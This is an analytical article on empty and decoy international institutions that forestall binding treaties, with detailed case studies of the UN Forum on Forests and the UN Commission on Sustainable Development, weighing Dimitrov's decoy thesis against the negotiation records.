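# Decoy and empty international institutions that forestall binding treaties

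## What empty and decoy institutions are

An empty institution is an international body or agreement whose own rules stop it from making policy, funding it or carrying it out. A decoy institution is one that governments use to deflect demands for a binding treaty, by answering that a forum or declaration already deals with the problem. An institution can be one without being the other, because "empty" describes how states designed it and "decoy" describes how they use it. Both ideas come from the study of environmental diplomacy, where long negotiations over forests and climate ended in institutions with few powers. They are also relevant to AI, which governments discuss largely through summits, a UN dialogue and voluntary commitments. It is not clear whether these arrangements lead towards binding rules or take their place.

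### Treaties, soft law, mandates and consensus

A binding treaty is a written agreement that creates legal obligations for the states that join it. These obligations vary widely in strictness. Radoslav Dimitrov, a political scientist at Western University in Canada, described this range in The Ecopolitics Podcast's *Multilateral Agreements and Institutions in Global Ecopolitics* (2021). He had by then spent two decades around UN environmental talks, partly on the European Union's climate delegation. Conventions tend to be broad frameworks, while protocols tend to be specific. Some of the about 1,300 multilateral environmental agreements are so loose that they resemble political declarations, and hardly any penalise states that break their commitments. Most states keep most of their commitments anyway, which Dimitrov considers one of the puzzles of his field.

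If he is right, a treaty is worth having even when no court enforces it, and a state that does not want to change its behaviour has reason to avoid one. But high compliance does not by itself show that a treaty works. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) cites the legal scholar Kal Raustiala's distinction between compliance, which means only that behaviour matches the rule, and effectiveness, which means that the rule caused the behaviour. A treaty that requires only what states already do will have high compliance even though it changes nothing.

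Soft law consists of declarations, principles, codes and guidelines that carry no legal obligation. Gregory Shaffer, a lawyer, and Mark Pollack, a political scientist, prefer a sliding scale to a sharp line between soft and hard law. They borrow the scale from Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who grade an agreement by obligation (whether it is binding), precision (how clearly it states what to do) and delegation (whether a third party, such as a court, interprets and applies it). On this scale, a formally binding treaty with vague duties and no judge is still rather soft. Governments often have legitimate reasons to choose softer agreements, which take less effort to negotiate, intrude less on sovereignty and are easier to revise when the facts are uncertain.

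A mandate is the text that sets out what a body may and may not do. Diplomats negotiate mandates word by word, and the omissions are usually deliberate.

Under a consensus rule, any participating state can block a decision. Dimitrov gives the example of a 2007 meeting in Valencia of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. Scientists had drawn the first world map of how climate change would affect water supply. Saudi Arabia objected to including it, the other delegations argued for a day and a half, and the report appeared without the map. Governments can override an objection, as they did at Cancún in 2010 when they adopted a set of climate agreements despite Bolivia's opposition. But a consensus rule still pulls texts towards what the least willing state will accept, so a weak text alone is poor evidence that the states behind it wanted a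 weak one.

### Why create a powerless body at all?

After talks on deforestation had repeatedly failed, governments founded the UN Forum on Forests and deliberately withheld decision-making powers from it. *Hostage to Norms* (Dimitrov, 2005) starts from this case and examines why states that cannot agree on a policy would create an institution without one, rather than simply stop negotiating.

Standard theories of cooperation do not explain empty institutions well. Shaffer and Pollack observe that scholars of hard and soft law usually assume that states cooperate because they all stand to gain. A body that can decide nothing produces no such gain, yet it still needs a budget, a staff and a calendar of meetings. The usual argument for soft law explains these bodies no better, because it depends on a non-binding text guiding at least someone's conduct.

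Dimitrov told The Ecopolitics Podcast that states deliberately design some agreements to look like policy but deliver none. He calls them "hollow agreements" or "empty institutions" and uses the two terms interchangeably. By his account, the forest forum could not formulate policy, implement it, or fund anyone else's, which gives a workable test for emptiness. The test is strict, since a committee that writes voluntary safety standards is making policy and so does not count as empty.

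He then offers three hypotheses about why such bodies exist. The first is that they pre-empt rules. In the 2005 article he argued that states sometimes design "decoy" institutions to forestall governance. In the podcast he said that once such a body exists, governments cite it as proof that they need nothing further, and the pressure for a treaty fades.

Another possible motive is to hide the failure of the talks behind a new organisation with an imposing title. Dimitrov argues that if the talks had ended with no agreement of any kind, the public and campaign groups would have known it and gone on pushing. Treaty opponents need not be the only ones with this motive, since a minister who fought for a treaty and lost may also prefer to have something to announce at home.

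The remaining hypothesis concerns what Dimitrov calls the norm of environmental multilateralism, a shared expectation that states should deal with environmental problems together. Abandoning a failed initiative would violate this norm, so governments keep the initiative alive in a form that commits them to nothing. Dimitrov uses the norm to explain why the forest forum was created and why every state took part in it. He concludes that a norm most people would call good can produce empty institutions, which feed doubts about whether global governance works at all.

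All three hypotheses may hold in the same negotiation, but each would produce different evidence. If pre-emption is the main motive, one would expect treaty opponents to propose the body and bring it up again whenever a treaty returns to the agenda. Concealment should produce relief on all sides and a joint announcement of success. The norm is the hardest to test because the universal participation it explains is also the main evidence for it. Independent support would have to come from other sources, such as diplomats who admitted in private that their government saw no use in the body and joined because staying out would have looked bad.

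### Design and use

In the 2005 article, "decoy" refers both to how states build a body and to what they want it for. There are good reasons to distinguish the two.

An empty body can be harmless. If no state is seeking a treaty on a subject, a discussion forum on it does not forestall one, and its members may learn something from one another. A body with real content, meanwhile, can serve as an excuse for inaction. Dimitrov's example is the Paris Agreement of 2015, the climate treaty under which each government must draw up a climate plan and make it more ambitious every five years. He does not consider it clearly empty, since many of its negotiators wanted strong policy and the duty to tighten the plans is binding. But he told The Ecopolitics Podcast that because each government writes its own plan, countries such as Saudi Arabia or Russia could point to their membership to excuse weak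 policies at home. He helped to negotiate the agreement for the EU, which gives him some stake in defending it, but governments could use membership as an excuse whether or not he is right that the agreement has real content.

A lack of binding force does not make a body empty, let alone a decoy. *Low-Cost Institutions*, an essay by Abbott and Benjamin Faude published by E-International Relations, describes a class of bodies that rest on informal understandings and can adopt only non-binding standards. Its opening examples include the Financial Action Task Force, which states set up in 1989 to combat money laundering, and the Proliferation Security Initiative of 2003, which targets shipments of weapons of mass destruction. The initiative's founders chose it over an amendment to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. This left them without the authority to stop ships on the high seas, which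 was a real loss of legal power, but the choice makes little sense as a way of avoiding action.

Empty and decoy institutions also differ from institutions that simply fail. In 1998 the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank pressed Indonesia, then in a financial crisis, to overhaul its bankruptcy law. Debtor companies and many private banks had no part in designing the law, and once it was in force they used money, expertise and delay to obstruct it. Shaffer and Pollack, who take the case from the sociologists Terence Halliday and Bruce Carruthers, report that the reformers then turned to a UN trade law commission, which issued a new guide to insolvency legislation in 2004. People who meant a scheme to work tend to try to repair it when it fails, but those who wanted an empty body have no reason to, because it is doing what they intended.

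### How soft law and binding law affect each other

Long before anyone wrote about decoys, lawyers asked whether voluntary arrangements help or hinder binding rules, and they mostly answered that they help. Shaffer and Pollack distinguish three possible relations between the two.

States can treat soft and hard law as alternatives and pick whichever suits the problem. For example, the United States and the EU, whose policies against monopolies and cartels often converge, helped build the International Competition Network to spread competition law by soft means.

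Soft law can also complement treaties, by preparing the way for a new one or filling in the details of an existing one. Governments first dealt with damage to the ozone layer through soft instruments, at American prompting, and moved to binding agreements once EU members came to support them.

Shaffer and Pollack add a third relation, in which soft and hard law are antagonists. During the trade talks that produced the World Trade Organization (WTO), the EU wanted an exception for films and other cultural goods, while the United States wanted open markets. Neither fully prevailed, and the EU took its case elsewhere. European governments adopted a declaration on cultural diversity in 2000, and UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, adopted a global one in 2001. A UNESCO convention followed in 2005, with only the United States and Israel opposed. Shaffer and Pollack regard the convention as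 soft law in the form of a treaty, because it contains no real obligations and no binding way to settle disputes. Governments can cite it in their defence when trade rules threaten their support for domestic film. The relation depends on which two texts are compared, since the declarations complemented the convention that grew out of them but were antagonists to WTO law. Shaffer and Pollack (2011) found similar conflicts in security, where states and other actors used non-binding pronouncements to undermine long-standing binding norms, including those on the use of force.

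In their account, soft law tends to grow into hard law or support it when the powerful states agree on what they want. When those states disagree over who will bear the burden, each side uses legal texts against the other. They suspect that earlier scholars generally saw hard and soft law as complements because those scholars had mostly studied cases in which the United States and the EU agreed. They also insist that legal instruments do nothing by themselves, so researchers should ask which states use them and for what purpose.

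The typology does not quite cover decoys, however. All the antagonists that Shaffer and Pollack describe work against existing law, while a decoy works against a treaty that nobody has yet written. Its effect is much harder to see, because any harm consists of something that did not happen. Even with existing law, Shaffer and Pollack concede to a critic in *The Interaction of Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that there is no clear line between complementary and antagonistic norms, since new law often begins with somebody contesting the old.

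### The evidence, and four questions

The case for decoys therefore relies heavily on Dimitrov's fieldwork. He has taken part in UN environmental negotiations since 1999, has had a formal role on the EU's climate delegation since 2009, and closely followed the drafting of the forest forum's mandate. Few scholars have had comparable access. He told The Ecopolitics Podcast that civil society observers at UN talks may watch the opening and closing sessions but are excluded from many of the working groups where delegates settle the text, and from all informal consultations between delegations.

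His account is difficult to check because the talks took place behind closed doors. Much of it rests on one participant's notes, and other researchers cannot observe the talks for themselves. In the climate talks he worked for a delegation that, by his own description, had always wanted strong treaties, so he was judging the motives of his opponents. He also says that most diplomats feel in the dark for much of a negotiation. The failed talks he discusses in the interview, on forests and at Copenhagen, both ended with an institution or an accord. A test of whether a norm stops states from walking away should ideally include talks that they did walk away from.

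These weaknesses affect some of Dimitrov's claims more than others. Anyone can read a body's mandate to see whether it withholds the power to make, fund or carry out policy, so showing that a body is empty doesn't require his notes. His claims about a body's purpose do rely on them, and intent is hard to prove even with good notes. It therefore makes sense to judge each body by what can be documented.

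Who proposed an institution, what its mandate excludes, and how governments later cited it can help show whether it is a decoy. A powerless forum is more suspect if treaty opponents proposed it than if treaty advocates proposed it as the most they could get, although a proposal from opponents may also be an honest compromise. A power that delegates struck out during drafting is stronger evidence than one that nobody thought to include. The closest to direct evidence is a government arguing, when somebody later proposed binding rules, that the existing forum made a treaty unnecessary.

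Calling an institution a decoy also requires judging what would probably have happened without it. No document can show this, and accusations of decoy-making are most often too hasty on this point. If the most powerful states would have refused a treaty anyway, the empty body may have spared them some embarrassment without preventing any rules. The charge is stronger where a treaty was within reach, with willing states and a draft under discussion, and the new body took attention and negotiating time that the draft needed.

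## Forests: from the Rio summit to the UN Forum on Forests

Dimitrov developed the idea of a decoy from the UN's forest talks, which had gone on for a decade when governments founded the UN Forum on Forests in 2000. Reporters and UN staff documented the talks fairly thoroughly at the time, so readers can compare his account with theirs.

### A failed treaty bid and two rounds of discussion

Before the UN Conference on Environment and Development met in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, industrialised countries wanted a binding convention on forests. Developing countries, prominently Malaysia, refused because they regarded the forests on their territory as theirs to manage. Governments signed conventions on climate and biodiversity at Rio, but on forests they adopted only the Forest Principles, whose official title begins "Non-legally binding authoritative statement of principles". REDD-Monitor's *The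 Glasgow Declaration on forests is far from unprecedented* (2021), a campaign blog's response to a forest pledge at that year's climate summit, traces a long line of UN forest declarations back to the Principles and dismisses them all as meaningless.

The treaty question soon came back. In 1995 the UN set up an Intergovernmental Panel on Forests, which met for two years. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, delegates could not agree on financial aid, on trade, or on whether to begin negotiating a convention. The panel passed a list of options up the UN hierarchy. In June 1997 the General Assembly replaced it with an Intergovernmental Forum on Forests and asked the forum to seek consensus on future arrangements, such as "a legally-binding instrument", the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. This put a treaty formally on the agenda, but delegates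 at the first meeting stressed the need to carry out what the panel had already proposed, according to the report of the Intergovernmental Forum on Forests (1997). Together, the panel and the forum produced more than 270 proposals for action, none of them binding.

By 2000 the dispute over a forest treaty no longer divided rich countries from poor ones. Canada led the campaign for a treaty. The India Environment Portal's *United Nations*, a news item from March 2000, lists the European Union and Russia as Canada's allies and the United States, Switzerland, New Zealand and India as opponents. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported during the talks that Poland and Armenia also wanted the text to lead to a binding instrument, and that Papua New Guinea supported Canada's approach. Norway would accept a new UN body only as an interim step towards a permanent legal commitment. Unlike the news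 item, Dimitrov does not count Switzerland among the opponents. Five years later, Swiss delegates were promoting a voluntary code while pointing out that a treaty would make it easier to obtain funds.

### The night of 11 February 2000

The last session of the Intergovernmental Forum on Forests opened in New York on 31 January 2000 and was due to end on 11 February. On the morning of the 11th, its co-chairman, Bagher Asadi of Iran, told reporters that most participants agreed on a permanent successor within the UN. According to the United Nations' *In progress at UNHQ* (2000), the press office's note of the briefing, he expected the new body to develop, coordinate and monitor policy, and to start the process of drafting a legally binding instrument. The main open question was whether to start that process immediately or later.

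According to Dimitrov, the United States proposed the permanent forum, and its delegation refused any text that contained the words "negotiations", "legally binding" or "treaty". Canada, according to the India Environment Portal, refused to agree to the forum until it saw progress towards a treaty. Canada may have been using its consent as leverage because it had nothing else to withhold. But its refusal also suggests that Canada, the leading advocate of a treaty, already saw the forum as a possible substitute and did not want to consent without getting something in return.

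The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Fourth Session of the Intergovernmental Forum on Forests* (2000) gives a timed account of the night. A smaller negotiating group met in the afternoon and again at nine in the evening without settling the matter. When the full meeting resumed at two in the morning, the spokesman for the G-77 and China, the bloc of developing countries, said the debate had come down to a couple of words with stronger or weaker connotations. Canada wanted a reference to developing a legal framework. The bloc objected to the word "develop" and complained that the draft contained no financial commitments.

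Soon after 2:15 on Saturday 12 February, Asadi invited a handful of delegations into a back room. They talked for two and a half hours while most of the others waited outside and heard rumours of deadlock. At 5:11 the Canadians came out and reported that everyone was satisfied with the paragraph on a legal instrument. Asadi read out the agreed wording at 5:55, and his Finnish co-chairman closed the session at 6:50. Dimitrov gives the date as Saturday 13 February, but the error doesn't affect his argument.

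The delegations had agreed that within five years there would be a decision on whether to recommend "the parameters of a mandate for developing a legal framework". Before there could be a treaty, somebody would have to consider the question and recommend parameters. ECOSOC, the UN's Economic and Social Council, and the General Assembly would have to turn these into a mandate, and states would have to negotiate the framework. Even then, the "legal framework" might not be binding. According to Dimitrov, the wording avoided all three terms that the Americans had ruled out, while Canada got the word "developing" and the developing countries got a sentence about financial provisions in any future framework. In the closing speeches, Canada's delegate said he was proud of achieving what his country had wanted for so long, and the American delegate spoke of a new stage in forest policy.

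The public record differs from Dimitrov's account in one respect. It shows the G-77 and China resisting stronger wording in the open meeting, and it hardly mentions the Americans before the closing speeches. Both accounts can be right, since the Americans may have stated their conditions earlier in the session or in private. But a reader with only the public record would probably have named the developing countries as the main obstacle.

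Asadi had publicly listed starting work on a binding instrument as a function of the new body. Between Friday morning and Saturday morning, that function was reduced to considering whether to recommend the terms on which others might start the work. Delegates had discussed the stronger version and somebody had refused it, so the omission was deliberate.

### What the Forum may do

ECOSOC adopted Resolution 2000/35, which founded the Forum, without a vote on 18 October 2000. The UN's library lists the resolution under the name of the talks that produced it, as *Report on the 4th session of the Intergovernmental Forum on Forests* (ECOSOC, 2000). A briefing paper by the UN's food and agriculture agency (FAO, 2001) reproduces most of the text.

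Dimitrov says that a single paragraph holds the Forum's whole substantive mandate. He presumably means paragraph 3(c), which gives the Forum two tasks. The first is set out in the clause about parameters that delegates had agreed at dawn, and the second is to "take steps to devise approaches" to financial support and technology transfer. But paragraph 2 lists six much wider functions, including promoting the earlier proposals for action, monitoring progress through government reports, and providing a forum for "continued policy development and dialogue".

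One argument for the narrow reading is that the six functions strictly belong to the "international arrangement on forests", which also includes a partnership of international organisations, while paragraph 3(c) is addressed to the Forum itself. The official report on the Forum's first year, published by the United Nations (2001), also goes straight from the general objective to the two tasks in that paragraph.

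The resolution's wording nevertheless fits the wide reading better. Paragraph 3(c) introduces its two tasks with "inter alia", so they are examples, not a complete list. A later paragraph asks the Forum to improve coordination in policy development, and ECOSOC's agenda for the Forum's first session included a plan of action for the earlier proposals. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 12–16 February 2001* (2001) also explained that ECOSOC had set up the Forum to carry out the wider functions. Policy development was therefore part of the Forum's mandate, and the resolution contains more than Dimitrov claims.

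These functions came with few powers. The Forum may promote, facilitate, monitor and recommend, but nothing in the published text lets it impose a duty on a government. ECOSOC asked donors for voluntary contributions to a trust fund, chiefly so that the Forum and its secretariat could start work early rather than to finance forest projects. Even so, the Forum was never completely empty by Dimitrov's test, because it could write voluntary policy whenever its members agreed, though it couldn't oblige or pay anyone to follow it.

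The need for general agreement came more from delegates' working practices than from the Forum's mandate. ECOSOC opened the Forum to all UN members with full voting rights, but in practice delegates sought consensus. By 2005, participants were complaining that a minority was blocking what the majority wanted.

### Why treaty advocates also wanted a weak forum

In 2001 delegates had to turn the resolution into a programme of work. Dimitrov reports that treaty advocates, too, helped to keep the Forum weak at this stage. This made tactical sense because the treaty question was due to return within five years. A visibly inadequate forum would support the case for a convention, while one that set policy and found money for it would have given opponents a good argument that no convention was necessary. Opponents wanted a weak forum because a strong one might have grown into the kind of authority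 they were trying to avoid.

If both camps preferred a weak body, we cannot tell from its weakness whose plan it served. The American proposal and the changes made on the last night are better evidence that the body was a decoy than anything in the design that followed.

The advocates' strategy also depended on the Forum taking the treaty clause seriously, and the Forum handled it slowly. At its first session, in June 2001, the Forum recommended expert groups on the parameters of a legal framework, on finance and on monitoring. Delegates did not settle the groups' terms of reference until the third session, in 2003. The group on a legal framework reported to the fifth session, in May 2005, when the five years were nearly over. Its co-chairs said that binding and non-binding options would need many of the same building blocks, but that a binding instrument would add a legal duty to report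 and would signal that forests were a global priority. Participants later asked why the draft texts prepared for that session did not mention the expert groups' results.

### The treaty question in 2005

The compromise of February 2000 had been designed for the fifth session. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *5th Session of the UNFF* (2005) records in detail what delegations asked for there. The EU called a binding instrument the best option and proposed that the General Assembly set up a negotiating committee. South Korea supported the EU, and Canada and Norway also wanted a treaty. China favoured one that balanced national sovereignty with international obligations, while Argentina preferred a binding text but did not insist on it. Brazil and Nigeria opposed a binding instrument, India called it premature, and New Zealand thought it had too little support. The United States asked for the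 paragraph on a binding instrument to be deleted. The G-77 and China proposed returning to the question in 2015, but acknowledged that some of their members disagreed.

The 2005 record contains some examples of the excuse that Dimitrov described to The Ecopolitics Podcast. Brazil rejected a treaty, quantified targets and even a voluntary code, while its delegate stressed the importance of the Forest Principles and said that the ideal outcome would strengthen existing instruments. Nigeria opposed a treaty and called for strengthening the Forum. When asked to accept a voluntary code of forest management, the United States suggested that the decision that delegates were already drafting should count as the code.

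But governments that sincerely preferred to repair an existing body before building a new one would have said much the same. Hardly anyone in 2005 claimed that the Forum was good enough. The American delegate said the existing arrangement had failed to put forests high on the political agenda, and even countries that had previously praised the Forum conceded that it had serious faults. Brazil's use of the Forest Principles is the clearest example of deflection in the session, and it relied more on that 1992 text than on the Forum.

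Some European positions also suggest the tactic that Dimitrov attributes to treaty advocates. The EU and Switzerland objected to strengthening the Forum's secretariat and widening its mandate. In the working group, the EU first asked to delete the passage establishing a voluntary code, but later joined Canada in pushing for a detailed code. European delegates had indicated that they would abandon the whole process if nothing significant changed.

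The meeting broke down over measures weaker than a treaty. The EU had opened with targets for 2015, including halving the global rate of deforestation. Brazil and the United States resisted, and delegates spent a long time debating whether to say "strategic objectives" or "global goals". Europe and Canada gave up quantified targets in the hope of firm deadlines, but did not get them. Brazil accepted "goals", including one to reverse forest loss, on the condition that no one had to achieve them. Many delegations would agree only if there was new money, but no donor country accepted a global forest fund. The donors answered "No goals, no money", but few developing countries were persuaded that money would follow if they did accept goals.

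The session ended without a decision on the Forum's future or even a ministerial statement, and delegates sent the unfinished text to the next year's session. Nigeria, speaking for the African group, traced the failure to events five years earlier, when delegates founded the Forum and scheduled its review for 2005. Reporters from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin observed that every round of UN forest talks since 1990 had ended in an agreement to keep talking.

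### The voluntary instrument and the 2026 session

After 2005 governments effectively gave up on the treaty. At the Forum's sixth session, in February 2006, they asked the seventh to adopt a non-binding instrument. The resulting resolution, ECOSOC's *Outcome of the sixth session of the United Nations Forum on Forests* (2006), reaffirms in its preamble the sovereign right of states to exploit their own resources. In April 2007 the seventh session adopted a non-legally binding instrument on all types of forests. The instrument came with a work programme up to 2015, and delegates agreed to develop a voluntary financing mechanism.

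The 2005 draft had mentioned the 2015 review as an occasion to reconsider a treaty. In 2015, members renamed the text the UN Forest Instrument and extended the arrangement to 2030. A strategic plan followed in 2017 with six global goals, the first being to reverse the loss of forest cover by 2030. The main outcomes listed in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *21st Session of the UNFF* (2026) include this plan and a financing network, but no treaty talks.

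About 400 people attended the session of May 2026, which opened with a new report on these goals. Forest area had shrunk by 40 million hectares in ten years, and 16 million hectares of primary forest had disappeared between 2015 and 2025, although the carbon stored in the world's forests had increased. Governments and others had spent $84 billion on sustainable forest management in 2023, against an estimated annual need of $300 billion. These figures show that forest loss, which led states to ask for a treaty, continues, but they don't measure the Forum's effect, because nobody knows how much forest would have disappeared without it.

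The causes of the Forum's own difficulties are easier to identify. Only 48 countries, less than a quarter of the members and four fewer than in the previous round, submitted the voluntary reports meant to inform the assessment. Contributions to the trust fund fell by 53% in 2025, and UN-wide cuts reduced the secretariat's regular budget by 15%. Delegates from the United States, previously one of the largest donors, appeared once during the week, to dissociate themselves from the election of an Iranian vice-chair.

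One participant thought the Forum struggled to attract money because it was "a talk shop". Large environmental funds such as the Green Climate Fund finance forest work, but the Forum cannot apply to them because it does not carry out projects, a result of the limits states wrote into its mandate in 2000. A few donors have turned instead to the Tropical Forest Forever Facility. This fund was launched at the 2025 climate summit in Brazil and had already secured $6.7 billion in pledges.

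The Forum has still done some useful work. Its financing network, which helps countries find and apply for money, has supported 39 of them since 2015. The Forum also collects reports and brings every government together to discuss forests, which no other body does. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin concluded that it still had an important role, whether as leader or promoter. This work suggests that the Forum does not now exist purely to deflect demands for a treaty, but it is weak evidence of why states created the Forum, because institutions can acquire purposes that their founders did not have.

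Members have begun to prepare a final review of the arrangement in 2030. In May 2026, Malaysia came closest to proposing a treaty, recommending an enhanced framework similar to those of the climate and biodiversity conventions.

### Was a treaty ever possible?

The strongest alternative to Dimitrov's explanation is that governments disagreed too deeply for any treaty, with or without the Forum. The 2005 session supports this view, because governments that would not accept a voluntary code, or goals they had to achieve, were not close to accepting binding duties. The EU and Switzerland, which advocated a treaty, also joined the United States in opposing the global forest fund, although many developing countries had made new money a condition of any serious agreement. In 2000, delegates were still arguing about whether to begin negotiating a treaty, so no text was near completion.

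Treaty advocates could have gone ahead without the opponents. The EU, Canada, Russia, Norway, South Korea and China, which together had a great deal of forest, each spoke for a binding instrument at some point between 2000 and 2005. But a convention without Brazil and the United States would have left out two of the world's largest forest countries and one of its largest economies. Members might also have feared that their timber industries would lose business to countries outside the convention. There is no good evidence that the willing states were preparing such a convention and that the Forum diverted them from it. The evidence that treaty opponents wanted the Forum as a substitute for a treaty is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the Forum prevented one.

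Malaysia helped lead the opposition to a forest convention at Rio and later came out in favour of one, but its change of position made no visible difference. If a few large timber exporters had been the real obstacle, losing the opposition of one of the most prominent should have had some effect. The lack of any effect suggests that the opposition was broad, or that the decisive opponents were elsewhere.

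Dimitrov argues that the Forum relieved public pressure for a treaty, but many environmental groups opposed a forest convention. They had little reason to trust one written by the same governments, and a weak convention could have given official approval to industrial logging. In 2005 their representative at the Forum asked governments to deal with forests under the biodiversity convention instead, and criticised the Forum for promoting single-species plantations. Some groups mainly objected that governments ignored what they had already agreed. World Rainforest Movement's *To UNFF or not to UNFF*, written around the time of the Forum's creation, complained that states had drawn up more than a hundred proposals against deforestation and that the gap between stated aims and action was still growing. If the groups best placed to demand a treaty did not want one, the Forum had less pressure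 to deflect than Dimitrov's argument requires.

Governments also wrote rules and spent money on forests outside the Forum. The Global Environment Facility, a fund that finances work under several environmental treaties, told the 2026 session that it had invested $6 billion in sustainable forest management across 172 countries since 1991. Governments have also used trade policy. In 2023 the EU adopted a law against importing certain goods produced on recently deforested land, though it has repeatedly postponed applying it. The president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, told the same session that trade agreements should include sustainable forest management. She pointed to the EU's agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur, in which the Paris climate agreement is an essential clause.

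These measures do not add up to a forest treaty. Jamie Sommer, writing for an advocacy site, argues that the forest provisions in other environmental treaties leave gaps, even when combined with the agreements on tropical forests. Rules written for another purpose also steer forest policy toward that purpose. In 2024 IUFRO, the international union of forest research organisations, published a scientific review of forest governance that updated an earlier assessment and called for better coordination. In *Reducing forests to carbon sinks poses risk*, a news item about the review from the University of Oxford's Environmental Change Institute, the researchers warned that climate policy had encouraged people to treat forests as stores of carbon to be traded. They said the resulting markets often put short-term profit ahead of sustainability and justice, and that community-led finance had so far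 played only a small part.

The move to other forums helps explain why so few states have asked for a forest treaty since 2007. A government that wants binding rules on forests can now pursue them through trade law or the climate and biodiversity conventions, without first persuading every member of the Forum. The move cannot explain why states failed to agree on a treaty in 1992 or 2000, because most of the measures in those forums came later.

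## The UN Commission on Sustainable Development

Governments created the UN Commission on Sustainable Development in 1992 to follow up the Rio summit. Its main job was to review progress on Agenda 21, the summit's non-binding action plan, whose 40 chapters cover topics from toxic waste to the role of trade unions. The Commission held 20 sessions between 1993 and 2013 and relied throughout on information that governments chose to provide.

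### Who wanted the Commission

The United States proposed the forest forum, but it did not want the Commission on Sustainable Development. Chasek (1997), in *The United Nations Commission on Sustainable Development*, reports that the American and British governments opposed in principle the creation of any new UN body. Campaign groups and several other governments, from both rich and poor countries, eventually overcame their resistance.

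Dodds (2013), in *Commission on Sustainable Development*, recalled that Norway, some developing countries and Maurice Strong, who ran the Rio summit, had hoped for a new council of the General Assembly or an "Ecological Security Council". Campaign groups then suggested a commission under ECOSOC as a compromise, and the Malaysian ambassador Razali Ismail persuaded the G-77 to support it. Dodds attended Rio and every session of the Commission, but he is not a detached witness, since he worked for campaign groups throughout those years. Chasek's account cites a chapter that Dodds co-wrote, so it doesn't independently corroborate his. If they are right, the Commission was the most that supporters of a strong institution could get.

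Delegates negotiated the Commission's mandate in New York between 11 November and 15 December 1992. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that many G-77 members wanted to confine the Commission to reviewing Agenda 21. They opposed letting it make recommendations on the need for new legal instruments, a function that most developed countries considered very important. The compromise let the Commission make recommendations on "the need for new cooperative arrangements". That wording could cover treaties, but delegates had deliberately avoided mentioning legal instruments. Many of these developing countries had resisted a forest convention at Rio a few months earlier, which may explain their caution.

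Not every developing country wanted a weak body. According to the United Nations record, South Korea asked in the General Assembly debate that autumn for a "sufficiently empowered" organ to monitor progress, with targets and schedules rather than speeches.

### Voluntary reports

The UN General Assembly adopted the Commission's founding resolution, *Institutional arrangements to follow up the United Nations Conference on Environment* (1992), without a vote on 22 December 1992. Under the resolution, the Commission was to consider what governments told it about their activities, their problems and any other issues they found relevant. The text mentions national reports only as one example of the form this information might take, which is weaker than Dimitrov's description that it "invited" them. Elsewhere in the resolution, the Assembly requested reports from the UN's specialised agencies and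 invited the World Bank to report regularly, but the clause on governments contains no such request or invitation.

Delegates argued for more than a week about how to organise the Commission's sessions. The European Community wanted a separate part of each session to deal with national implementation. Many G-77 members and China refused, partly because they thought it would be used to monitor whether countries were complying with Agenda 21. The resolution left the matter to the Commission.

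At its first session, in June 1993, the Commission had to decide what a national report should contain. According to Chasek, developing countries wanted reports to be voluntary, with no guidelines or standard format set by the secretariat, and they wanted nobody to examine individual reports or compare one country's with another's. Their main concern was that donors might tie aid to the reports. The Commission gave the secretariat some guidelines for its own analysis, but let each government decide how often to report and in how much detail.

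There is less evidence that rich states resisted a duty to report because they feared criticism. Australia and the Nordic countries asked only for short reports limited to the year's topics. But a strict review would have embarrassed donors as well as recipients, because the Commission's mandate included monitoring progress towards the UN aid target of 0.7% of national income. Rich states had also questioned the need for a paragraph the G-77 had proposed on finance and technology transfer, and accepted it on condition that it did not go beyond Agenda 21. Strong had put the cost of Agenda 21 at $625 billion a year, with $125 billion to come from developed countries. According to Dodds, aid was about $60 billion at the time of the summit, then fell, and did not recover until 2002.

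Each concession made the reports less useful. The secretariat could not compare them because they had no common format, and it could publish only aggregate summaries because it was not allowed to discuss individual countries. Chasek found these summaries too general to support meaningful conclusions, and they played a marginal role in the Commission's meetings. She adds that most developing countries had never submitted a report.

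The number of reports did rise. *The Effectiveness of UN Environmental Institutions* (Andresen, 2007) gives 114 reporting countries for 1993–1997 and 149 for 1998–2002, most of which reported more than once. These figures are hard to reconcile with Chasek's statement about developing countries, but she relied on a 1996 study, and some countries may have reported for the first time in 1997, when the UN reviewed the five years since Rio. Governments sent another 405 reports on specific themes between 2004 and 2011, but IISD, a Canadian research institute, notes that their methods varied too much to compare countries directly. The lack of any baseline for judging the reports was therefore a bigger problem for the Commission than a shortage of them. Falsification seems to have been rare, according to research that Andresen cites, but missing and incomplete information was common.

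Dodds says instead that the removal of "mandatory reporting" after 2002 led governments to send junior officials or lose interest. Neither the resolution nor the decision of 1993 made reporting mandatory. He may mean that governments had come to expect an annual report from one another, though not as a legal duty. Losing that expectation could well have done harm.

Better reporting was possible, and Andresen points to the climate convention, where independent teams review what governments submit. Even under the Commission's weak system, preparing a report made ministries talk to one another and gave some states their first baseline data.

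### What a session produced

The Commission's session of May 1994 is a fairer test of Dimitrov's argument than its 2008 session, whose main recommendation was that ECOSOC take note of the session. By 2008, the Commission followed each year of review with a year of negotiation, and 2008 was a review year. The 1994 session came early, when hopes were high, and Klaus Töpfer, then Germany's environment minister, chaired it.

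Chasek lists the Commission's main results. It recognised that money for Agenda 21 had fallen well short of what was needed. It agreed that more efforts on technology transfer were essential, and acknowledged that more measures were needed to change wasteful consumption and production. It stressed the importance of exchanging information, called for closer cooperation with the World Bank and the world trade system, and backed continuing work on indicators of sustainable development. It also adopted new working methods, such as panel discussions. None of these results obliged anyone to act, and in most cases it is not clear who was supposed to make the additional efforts.

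The Commission was more specific about trade in hazardous chemicals, saying what should be done and by whom. It recommended that the relevant bodies seek legally binding status for prior informed consent, a procedure under which exporters may ship certain hazardous chemicals only if the importing country has agreed to receive them. It also said that the industrialised countries of the OECD should ban exports of dangerous substances to developing countries. Governments adopted a binding convention on prior informed consent in Rotterdam in 1998.

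Dodds credits the Commission with pushing for that convention and for another on persistent organic pollutants (toxic chemicals that break down very slowly). Chasek credits the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) with putting chemical safety and these pollutants on the agenda. Both can be right if UNEP did the preparatory work and the Commission added political support, but in that case the Commission probably contributed less.

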